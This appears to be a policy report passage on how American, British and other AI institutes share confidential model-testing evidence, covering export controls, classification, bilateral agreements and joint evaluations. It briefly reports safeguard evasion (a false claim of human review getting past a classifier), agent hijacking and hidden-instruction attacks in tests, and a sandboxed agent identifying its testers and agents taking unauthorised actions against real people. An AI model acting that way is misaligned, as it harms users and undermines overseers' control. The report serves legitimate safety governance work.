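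Unpublished test questions need the same export-control check, but published testing software such as Inspect mostly falls outside the controls. Britain has its own export controls on technology, so UK AISI's lawyers would face similar questions about sending a transcript abroad.

### Classification and the agreements that let secrets travel

Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, American officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could be expected to damage national security. Officials can therefore classify the results of CAISI's own tests, but a developer's weights and internal reports don't become classified merely because CAISI has seen them.

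CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, which evaluators need when their questions are secret. For example, evaluators have to know the correct answers to test whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon. Any result that would reveal the questions is also classified. The NSA's hacking tests under the June order are classified from the start. Wilson Sonsini points out that developers will receive their results only "as appropriate", and a developer can't pass on results to UK AISI if it hasn't received them.

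A developer's consent is not enough to share classified test results with another country, because the government controls their release. If Anthropic employees with security clearances learned from a classified test that a model was dangerous, they could not give the result to a British official without the US government's approval, even though their company owned the model.

Classified information can still go abroad under a security-of-information agreement. In these agreements, two governments promise to give each other's secrets equivalent protection, show them only to cleared people who need them, and pass them to nobody else without permission. The United States has had one with Britain since 1961 and signed others with the EU and Japan in 2007. The EU and Britain concluded one in 2020. These agreements allow sharing but do not require it. They also protect governments' secrets, not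 companies' rights, so a classified report containing a developer's trade secrets might still need the developer's consent under the Trade Secrets Act.

American officials could send UK AISI a classified finding through a channel more than 60 years old, but CAISI seems to have no gateway for sharing an ordinary confidential risk report. The classified channel favours close allies with cleared staff and secure computers. The British and Canadian institutes, for example, can use the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A new institute staffed by academics may have nobody cleared to read classified files.

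The position for each kind of evidence today is roughly this:

| Evidence | Do US export controls apply? | Can US officials classify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No general licence requirement for allies appears to exist. Commerce can impose one by letter. | Normally not, because the developer owns them. |
| Remote access to a model | Commerce claimed this power in June 2026, on doubtful legal grounds, and then withdrew the letter. | Normally not, though the government can restrict who takes part in a classified test. |
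| Scores and risk ratings | Very unlikely. | Yes, if a government agency produced them. |
| Test transcripts | Possibly, if they explain how to make or use a controlled item. | Yes, if a government agency produced them. |
| Test questions and methods | Mostly not for published tools. Possibly for unpublished questions on weapons or hacking. | Yes, if the government wrote or controls them. The NSA's tests are classified. |

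### Originator control

Intelligence agencies add a further condition, called originator control, to much of what they share. The agency that supplied the information must approve each new disclosure, including a quotation in someone else's report. American agencies mark such documents ORCON. The condition reassures agencies that a secret told to one partner won't reach another, and they would share less without it. The commitments between the FDA and the EMA contain a weaker version of it.

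EU law protects formally classified files more strictly. Under Article 9 of Regulation 1049/2001, the EU institutions can release a document classified as confidential or higher only if its originator agrees. A classified American report would therefore be better protected from a journalist's access request to the EU institutions than an ordinary business secret.

The same protection makes evidence harder for a regulator to use. Suppose American testers found that a model on sale in Europe could help attackers shut down a power grid, and the US government sent the result to the AI Office under originator control. The AI Office's staff could read it, but without American permission they couldn't show it to the developer, describe it to the public or cite it in an order restricting the model.

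EU bodies must give reasons for their decisions, and a company can challenge those reasons in court. In *Commission v Kadi* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice upheld the annulment of a measure freezing a Saudi businessman's assets, because EU officials had produced no evidence to support the allegations against him. The measure implemented a United Nations sanctions listing, but the Court did not accept the listing as a substitute for evidence. A fine based on an American report that nobody could see would probably be annulled for the same reason.

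The AI Office could instead use the report as a lead, run its own test of the model and base its decision on the result. This would take time, and the test might miss the danger if the Americans had kept their method secret. If the developer refused UK AISI access for a similar test, the institute would know about the danger but have no evidence it could publish.

Courts can also override originator control. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the British government to publish seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The Foreign Secretary had argued that publication would damage intelligence sharing with Washington. The judges ordered it largely because an American court had already published findings about his treatment. Parliament responded in 2013 with a law that limits such disclosure, so a similar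 claim would be less likely to succeed today. American officials who remember the case may still want to know whether a British court could order the release of classified AI test results.

### Whether the home government should go first

The case for home-first review is strongest for models that are unusually good at hacking. If such a model finds flaws in widely used software, the government needs time to repair its own systems before more people get access. Each extra tester also adds to the risk of theft. A 30-day head start is worth the delay if it lets the government fix serious flaws, and British testers could still examine the model before release if the developer waited for them. Home agencies may also hold secret information that the tests require, such as nuclear weapons data. The home government has legal power over the company, so it can act on what it finds.

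Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, puts the case in terms of national advantage. In remarks that The Next Web quotes, he called Anthropic's decision "just the start of what is to come". In his view, Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and a British-led network that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Some officials may well see it that way, which would give Washington a reason to want control, but it doesn't show that control makes anyone safer.

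The safety argument for withholding a model from British testers also depends on how widely the model is available. It is reasonable for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to approved partners, but much weaker for a model on general sale, because British hackers can subscribe to it.

The main argument against home-first review is that the delay may prevent the better test from happening before launch. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. In April, UK AISI found that a preview of Mythos was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August, its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. If the American review uses up the weeks before a launch, findings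 like these arrive after release, when a developer is less likely to change the model.

Critics also object to how the administration used its powers. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argued that the June letter was the compulsory approval scheme that the executive order had disclaimed, and that it had no published criteria. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, asked how voluntary pre-release review could be once the government had used export controls against a developer. The same question applies to the September request, because the company had lost its two best models for 18 days in June and so had good reason to agree.

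Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded from the Mythos 5.1 episode that governments should make independent testing mandatory. If Washington informally asked a developer to withhold a model from UK AISI, a British statute would let the developer answer that it had a legal duty to give access. The statute would not help against an American licence requirement. If the two laws conflicted, the developer could comply with both only by keeping the model out of Britain.

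Other governments could copy the American approach. Google DeepMind has an American parent company but is based in London, so the British government could claim the first look at its models for much the same reason. If each country insisted on testing its own companies' models first, small countries with no leading developer would always test last.

A short head start is easiest to defend when it applies only to models not yet on general sale, has a published time limit, and ends automatically unless officials find a specific problem. The June order, with its 30-day maximum, comes close to meeting these conditions. The September request, as reported, had no deadline, and UK AISI regained access only after a minister lobbied for it.

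## Agreements and joint tests between pairs of AI institutes

As far as public records show, CAISI and UK AISI have shared more confidential safety evidence than any other pair of AI authorities. In 2024 UK AISI sent CAISI its results on an unreleased model. The leading developers later gave both institutes access under separate agreements, so each could gather its own evidence and compare it with the other's. UK AISI's partnerships with several other countries mostly cover testing methods and staff exchanges.

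### The 2024 memorandum between Britain and the United States

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), which summarises its main points, the two institutes intended to:

- develop a shared approach to evaluating models
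- carry out at least one joint test on a model that was already open to the public
- work together on technical research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information from all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

Donelan gave Parliament the same list two weeks later, in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The promise to share information covers everything the institutes do, but it gives neither any new legal power. Because sharing must follow national law, CAISI gained no new authority to disclose information protected by the Trade Secrets Act. The word "contracts" presumably refers to the institutes' terms with developers, so a developer whose terms forbid sharing could still prevent it.

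Neither the summary nor Donelan's statement includes a confidentiality commitment. Neither covers how the receiving institute would protect evidence, whether it could pass the evidence to other agencies, or what would happen after a leak. The FDA and the EMA settled protection and onward sharing in their letters, and the FDA has staff instructions for handling leaks. The full memorandum may contain more than the summary.

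UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* adds that the two institutes would "share model access", which isn't in the government's summary. It is unclear what this meant, since one institute could hardly give the other access without the developer's help.

### The transfer of June 2024

Before launching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, Anthropic gave UK AISI a near-final version to test. Anthropic announced that UK AISI had completed its tests and shared the results with CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute) under the memorandum. The institutes had therefore used the memorandum within 80 days of its signature.

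In June, American officials were learning through the UK about an unreleased model made by Anthropic, an American company. CAISI did not sign its own testing agreement with Anthropic until August.

Anthropic's announcement and its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* describe what UK AISI sent only as "results". The addendum doesn't give the scores, list the subjects UK AISI tested, or show whether UK AISI also sent transcripts. Nothing suggests that CAISI received access to the model.

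Neither document mentions Anthropic's permission. But the company itself announced the transfer and presented it as a benefit of the partnership, so it presumably agreed beforehand. That would have satisfied UK AISI's duty of confidence.

*Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questioned how much the results were worth. It inferred that UK AISI had received only shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. The addendum also described the techniques for getting round the model's refusals as internal. The inference relies on what Anthropic didn't mention, so it can't settle what access UK AISI had. Still, CAISI could interpret a low British score only if it knew how UK AISI had obtained it, because Anthropic warned that even its own results might understate what a version without safety training could do.

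The transfer was also an easy case because Anthropic's own tests had found nothing above its safety thresholds, so the company had little reason to keep the British results from the United States. A developer that expected an alarming result just before a launch might be less willing to allow such a transfer.

### How a joint test avoids a transfer

Once CAISI had its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the two institutes could test a model together without either depending on the other's evidence. The developer gives each institute access to an unreleased version. Each runs its own tests, and both report initial findings to the developer before release. The institutes then compare methods and interpretations and publish a joint report.

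In a joint test, the developer gives its confidential information directly to each institute, so neither has to disclose it to the other. The institutes still exchange their own work, such as test designs and draft findings, and parts of it may reveal something about the model. The developer's consent to this exchange should be easy to get, because it has already chosen to trust both institutes.

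The UK and US institutes used this method twice in late 2024. Their report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release, and their report on OpenAI's o1 appeared on 18 December, 13 days after its release. These tests went beyond the memorandum, which had committed the institutes only to a test on a public model.

CAISI mainly used published tests, while UK AISI mainly used tests it had developed privately. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed, except in the row on improving AI models, where 100 percent means matching the best improvement humans achieved.

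| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: "apprentice" level hacking tasks, from a set of 47 of which 32 were private | 36% | 29% | 46% (36% in the summary) | 46% |
| CAISI: improving AI models, public tasks | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering, private tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
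| UK AISI: general reasoning, private tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

CAISI found the upgraded Claude slightly worse at hacking than the best comparison model, while UK AISI found it slightly better. CAISI's gap was one challenge out of 40, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error. A government that saw only one institute's result could have drawn too firm a conclusion.

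Both institutes also tried to break Claude's safeguards. US AISI used published techniques and UK AISI added private ones, and both usually succeeded. The full report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) lists one of UK AISI's techniques only as "Known Attack #1", apparently to avoid publicizing it.

The institutes were most guarded about biology. CAISI used LAB-Bench, a published set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. Without extra tools, Claude did much worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI also tested biology but published none of its findings for Claude or o1. It is unclear from the summaries whether CAISI saw them. The institutes worked together to interpret their findings, so CAISI probably saw at least the conclusions.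 If so, the unpublished biology results are the confidential evidence most likely to have passed between the institutes in these tests.

CAISI also had help from other US agencies in evaluating o1. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. Experts from the two cyber agencies read transcripts of the model's attempts. If a foreign institute sent CAISI a transcript without restricting its use, several other agencies might therefore see it too.

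The o1 results also show what a foreign reader can miss in a summary. In NIST's summary, o1 completed 36 percent of UK AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks and the best comparison model completed 46 percent, which makes o1 look clearly worse. In the full report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give 46 percent for both. The summary doesn't explain the difference, and somebody outside the institutes would need the underlying results to resolve it. OpenAI's system card for o1 would not help, because it leaves out the institutes' tests.

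### Work on safeguards in 2025

In 2025 the institutes spent more time helping developers repair their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both described this work on 12 September, and their accounts suggest different degrees of cooperation between the two governments.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a project with each institute. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and software on a person's behalf, and attacked the released version in July. Its staff found two previously unknown security flaws and at first thought that attackers couldn't use them. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI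 fixed the flaws within one business day.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI doesn't mention either institute seeing the other's findings.

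Anthropic gave both institutes the same kinds of material under their "respective agreements", according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They received early versions of its classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to get dangerous answers, along with documents on how the safeguards worked. They could also use models without any protection and see the classifiers' scores as they tested. The testers found that falsely claiming a human had reviewed the content could get past the filter. Another attack hid harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the single fault.

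Anthropic credits these discoveries to "government red-teamers" without specifying which institute made them, so it isn't clear whether the two institutes worked as one team. Two weeks later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) described CAISI's evaluations for both companies as done in partnership with UK AISI. UK AISI also praised the collaboration in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, and confirmed that both companies had given it unpublished details of their safeguards.

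Two institutes that have received the same documents can discuss them without revealing much. CAISI and UK AISI were probably in that position with Anthropic. CAISI's attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, however, would have been new to UK AISI, and sharing it would have been dangerous until OpenAI had fixed the flaws. A short delay would have removed most of that danger, which is one reason findings about a weakness can become easier to share with time.

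### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July. Moonshot isn't among the five developers that have agreements with CAISI, but the model was already public, so the institutes could test it without holding any of the company's confidential information.

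Unlike in 2024, they published a single set of results without separating CAISI's work from UK AISI's. The results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) come from two hacking tests:

- ExploitBench, a public set of 41 software flaws, measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the previous leader among models with public weights. It never managed to run its own code on the target. The strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
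- "The Last Ones" is UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models finished in six or seven.

Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

The comparison still depended on confidential access. The institutes ran the American models with their safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot do, so at least one institute needed the developers' cooperation. NIST doesn't say which institute ran those tests. If CAISI and UK AISI divided them, each must have let the other use results obtained through privileged access. The developers apparently accepted publication of the scores, since a score gives an attacker little help.

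### Why joint tests leave most countries out

Two institutes can jointly test a model before release only if the developer gives both of them access. A third institute that has no agreement with the developer cannot take part, even if CAISI and UK AISI both want it to. CAISI and UK AISI face the same problem when one of them loses access, as UK AISI did with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The published summary of their memorandum includes no right for British officials to see CAISI's results instead.

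An excluded institute can ask UK AISI for its findings, which usually requires the developer's consent. It can also test the product after release, with the safeguards switched on, or test models with public weights. In July 2026, UK AISI found that two leading public-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. An institute that tested only public-weight models would therefore learn about a new hacking ability months after it first appeared in a closed model.

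After UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from it. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she named France, Germany and Canada as partners and said that Britain would publish best practice on testing in July. Such guidance helps an institute design good tests, but a small institute can still test only what developers let it use.

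### The UK–Canada partnership and the Five Eyes

Britain and Canada have the most explicit arrangement for sensitive material. When they announced a partnership between their institutes in May 2024, it covered expertise, secondments and computing power, and the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* left the details to a later memorandum. UK AISI also agreed to let the Canadian institute use part of its priority allocation on Britain's public AI computers for joint research.

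The UK and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on the abilities and risks of the most advanced models and on how to test them. The governments will also explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities". They plan to improve information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting".

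The UK and Canada have not defined "sensitive reporting". It could mean intelligence about how hostile states use AI, which the Five Eyes already share, or include UK AISI's findings on a particular model. The second meaning would matter more because it would give Canada's institute a secure way to receive evidence about models it cannot test itself.

Suppose UK AISI finds, two weeks before a model's launch, that the model can break into patient records software that many Canadian hospitals use. British officials could classify the finding and send it to cleared officials in Canada. If nobody at the Canadian institute had the right clearance, Canada's signals intelligence agency could receive it instead.

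UK AISI would still owe the developer a duty of confidence, but a threat to hospitals would probably be serious enough to override it. The Canadians would also need British approval before using the report to warn the hospitals, and American approval if it contained classified material from CAISI. A warning without the technical details might reach the hospitals sooner.

### Other bilateral arrangements

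UK AISI's other partnerships are about methods. Australia and Britain signed a memorandum on 25 May 2026, while Australia was still setting up its institute. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists its aims as sharing information on new abilities and risks, doing joint research and supporting the international network of institutes. The memorandum also provides for staff exchanges, according to MLex's *UK, Australia announce AI security partnership* (2026).

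Germany and Britain issued a joint statement in June 2026, promising to share best practice on testing and to align their research. The German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security* states that the cooperation respects the powers of the EU AI Office. Germany could not, for example, use the partnership to give Britain the AI Office's files, which Article 78 also protects when Germany holds them.

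Japan and Britain agreed to deepen cooperation between their institutes on the science of testing, but Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes this as work through the international network. In October 2025, the United States made technology deals with Japan and South Korea that also call for CAISI to cooperate with those countries' institutes, chiefly on measurement and standards.

The EU AI Office signed an administrative arrangement on AI safety with Singapore in November 2024. It covers information exchange and joint testing, but there is no public sign that it contains the confidentiality guarantee that Article 78 requires.

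| Arrangement | What the partners plan to share | Do the published terms address confidential information? |
|---|---|---|
| US–UK (April 2024) | Information from all the institutes' activities | Only by requiring them to follow laws and contracts |
| UK–Canada (May 2024, renewed October 2026) | Findings on abilities and risks, testing methods | Yes, through Five Eyes channels for "sensitive reporting". Developers' secrets are not mentioned. |
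| UK–Australia (May 2026) | Information on abilities and risks, best practice, research | No |
| UK–Germany (June 2026) | Best practice, knowledge and expertise | No |
| UK–Japan | The science of testing, through the international network | No |

None of these published terms sets a security standard for the receiving institute's computers. UK AISI's experience suggests that partners should ask for one. In April 2026 UK AISI reported on an AI agent it had tested in a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. During a later hacking test, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. UK AISI disclosed the incident itself, and on 1 October it published an account of the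 security changes it had made and the work that remained. An institute considering sending it transcripts could use that account to decide what to ask for.

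## What the international network of AI institutes shares

CAISI and UK AISI also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), whose ten members work together on testing methods. The members have exchanged software, test questions and results on models that were already public. There is no public sign that they have used the Network to pass on a developer's confidential evidence.

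### Ten members and few rules

US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched the Network at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Its members first met in San Francisco that November. They are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) notes that Kenya joined after Seoul, and that Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but take part only through the EU.

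The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members adopted the present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also became its coordinator. According to the British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflects a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The American government describes its aims more politically. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI promises to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and to promote practices that "counter authoritarian influence".

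Adan and colleagues found in November 2024 that the Network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and thought it was more like a gathering than an organisation. It had no secretariat, so the British and American institutes arranged its meetings. Britain now coordinates the Network, but there are no published voting rules. The members' joint statements list what they agree on and leave the rest as open questions, which suggests they work by consensus.

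### What members promised to share

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out the members' plans for research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. They plan to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate". Their work on testing "may include" joint exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations, again "as appropriate". Each institute therefore decides for itself what to share, and can share nothing without breaking a commitment.

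The mission statement contains no confidentiality commitment and does not cover how a receiving institute should protect evidence, whether it may pass evidence on, or what happens after a leak. There is no public sign of a separate arrangement that does. Membership therefore wouldn't be enough for the EU AI Office to send developers' secrets to other members, because Article 78 of the AI Act requires a confidentiality arrangement first. It also wouldn't exempt CAISI from the Trade Secrets Act.

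If members exchanged confidentiality commitments in pairs, as drug regulators do, ten members would need 45 such exchanges. A single agreement signed by all ten would be simpler, but every sender would have to accept the secrecy law of the least protective member. The agreement might therefore cover only material that no member would mind becoming public.

### Three joint tests

The members have run three joint testing exercises. None of them used an unreleased model.

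| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | One closed model and three with public weights, all anonymous |
| Tests | Three public benchmarks | Public safety prompts in ten languages, a public hacking benchmark and a private French one | Agent tasks in nine languages, mostly from public benchmarks, and two public hacking benchmarks |

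In the first exercise, three institutes gave Meta's Llama the same set of school maths problems. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the US institute measured 96.4 percent accuracy, the UK institute 94.8 and Singapore's 89.9. The institutes shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's answers and how much reasoning it allowed. After correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

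On a reading test with some unanswerable questions, scores ranged from 73.3 for UK AISI to 82.7 for the American institute. No institute had made a mistake this time, but the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions.

If Singapore had tested an unreleased model and sent its partners only the score, they could not have found the fault in the maths result. They needed the transcripts and code, and transcripts are what a developer is least likely to let an institute circulate.

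For the second exercise, the members translated about 6,000 prompts into nine languages, including French and Telugu. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, privacy violations or copyright infringement, and others tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Both models were usually slightly safer in English. The trick prompts drew unacceptable answers most often, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably.

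The members also had another AI model grade the answers. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones, often because it accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help. Human verdicts also depended on the country. Canadian reviewers, who graded the Cantonese answers, noted that one copyright test prompt involved T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. In Britain, where copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death, the same answer could count as a failure. A partner that received only the Canadian verdict would not know that it depended on Canadian copyright law.

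The second exercise did use one piece of unpublished material. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), France supplied a hacking benchmark it had developed for internal use. UK AISI ran all 13,000 of the benchmark's prompts ten times on Mistral Large, but the members' summary gives no scores from these runs. France had written the test itself, so it did not need a developer's permission to share it.

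The third exercise covered agents, which are models that use tools such as email or file search to carry out a task. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful. In others the user made a harmless request, such as reading a file, but an attacker had hidden an instruction in the file to send away the user's money or data. All the tools were simulated.

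*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers passed about 46 percent of the closed model's attempts and 23 percent of the open model's. Each language had only 156 tasks, so a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation, so the pass rates may not predict how the models behave with real bank accounts.

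UK AISI led the hacking tests, with the EU AI Office and Australia, on two anonymous models, E and F. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process barely improved either model's results. The agents ran into faults in the test environment in 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

The published accounts disagree about the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues found that a higher temperature made Model E worse and hardly affected Model F. In UK AISI's summary, the two models are reversed. Both models have public weights, but the members withheld their names, so only the members can repeat the test and settle the disagreement.

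According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), the United States is not listed as a participant in the third exercise, but it had a representative at the Vancouver meeting where members discussed the results. The hacking tests did use CAISI's version of one benchmark.

The members could exchange logs and transcripts freely because they had chosen models and tests that needed little protection. That choice suited their stated aim of improving testing methods, but it means the exercises provide no evidence that ten institutes can keep shared material confidential.

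### What evaluators should record, and who may see it

In February 2026 the network's members published eight points of agreement, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, among other things, that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, report each test separately, estimate their uncertainty, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.

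The members did not settle what information evaluators should share and what they should withhold. They saw a tension between being open about methods and helping others reproduce dangerous capabilities, and thought it mattered less for harmless ones. Their own advice on repeatability runs into this problem, because an evaluator can't let others fully repeat a test on biological weapons without giving them the questions.

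The members completed their first best-practice guidance in July 2026, when they met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which takes its name from the Network's abbreviation, is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models built by somebody else. It advises them to:

- record the model's version, who hosted it, and the settings, prompts and code they used
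- document each change they made to improve the model's performance, and why they made it
- record whether safeguards were on or off, and any attempt to get round them
- tune the test on one set of questions and report results from another
- report uncertainty and any sign that the model knew it was under test
- keep full logs of what the model received and produced, including any automated grader's work.

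With such records, the three institutes could have found the fault in Singapore's maths score faster. An authority that received the records with a foreign risk report could also check how the testers reached their conclusions.

The guidance does not specify who should receive this information. Evaluators should document their choices so that "others" can judge whether a test was fair, but they only have to keep the logs, not send them to a government. The guidance also leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and studies of whether a model helps people do harm, which are likely to produce the most sensitive evidence. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to work on agents next.

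*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion post by Canada's institute on the website of the country's industry department, ISED, recommends openness by default, with the level of detail depending on the audience. It says the public should learn a test's purpose, method and limits. Trusted bodies such as governments could receive more under appropriate controls, and developers may need to know exactly which weaknesses the testers found. Evaluators should not publish questions about weapons or techniques for defeating safeguards, and they should withhold enough of their test questions to stop developers training models on them.

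The post suggests that evaluators could securely send the Network's members techniques for defeating safeguards. This is the clearest proposal from any member that the Network's institutes should receive sensitive findings. But it is one institute's view, and it doesn't describe the secure channel or what would happen if the developer objected. It also treats all ten members as equally trustworthy recipients.

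### Thurnherr's two questions

Lara Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, had proposed a more cautious approach in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025). She starts with information that would be useful to share because it builds trust, capacity or consensus among the institutes. She then asks whether it could include a company's sensitive proprietary information, and whether a leak could help somebody build more capable AI or harm national security.

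If the answer to both is no, the British and American institutes should share the information with the Network by default. If the answers are unclear, they should decide case by case. If the information is clearly sensitive, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might share it bilaterally with trusted allies. Six items show how this works:

| Information | Where Thurnherr places it | Why |
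|---|---|---|
| Testing software such as Inspect | Share by default | Helps other institutes start testing, at little risk |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Share by default | Would make a later international reporting system easier to set up |
| Detailed testing methods | Case by case | More institutes could run the tests, but so could people who want the dangerous answers |
| Result of a pre-release test, shared after release | Case by case | Builds a common view of the risks, but may still upset the developer |
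| The same result, shared before release | Trusted allies only | Could reach the developer's competitors or a rival state |
| Detailed report of a cyberattack on an AI company | Trusted allies only | Could show thieves how to steal a model |

Thurnherr also places results from tests on released models among the case-by-case items. Much of what the members exchanged in their joint exercises, including France's private hacking benchmark, therefore falls in the middle of her scale. Most of it was still easy to share because the models were already released and nearly all the tests were public.

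The categories are broad, and Thurnherr recommends that later researchers divide them further. For example, "evaluation results" can include both a maths score and a set of transcripts about growing a virus, which no institute would treat alike. Splitting the category by level of detail would help distinguish them.

Her use of the release date works better for commercial secrets than for dangerous information. Once a model is on sale, competitors can test it themselves, so they learn little from an old score. But a transcript showing how to get past a safeguard becomes useful to an attacker on launch day. The rule for transcripts should therefore depend on when the developer fixes the weakness. A separate rule should ban circulating material that stays dangerous whatever the developer does.

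Thurnherr writes from the position of the British and American institutes, as her title makes clear. She counts damage to their countries' lead in AI as a risk, which Kenya's institute has little reason to do. A result about hacking is most useful to Kenya before release, when the government can still warn banks and hospitals, but that is when Thurnherr would withhold it. Her idea of a trusted ally also became more complicated in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI. An institute that she treats as a source of evidence was then waiting for it too.

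She also assumes that developers cooperate voluntarily and might stop. She acknowledges that keeping their goodwill would matter less if the institutes gained the power to demand information, which the EU AI Office already has. Neither of her questions covers whether the law permits the transfer, so CAISI could decide that a report was worth sharing and still be unable to send it.

Her questions also do not distinguish between recipients. Canada's institute sorts its advice by audience but puts the ten members in one group. To decide on a real request, an institute would have to consider what the file contains and how well the particular partner can protect it.

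### Whether the Network should have tiers

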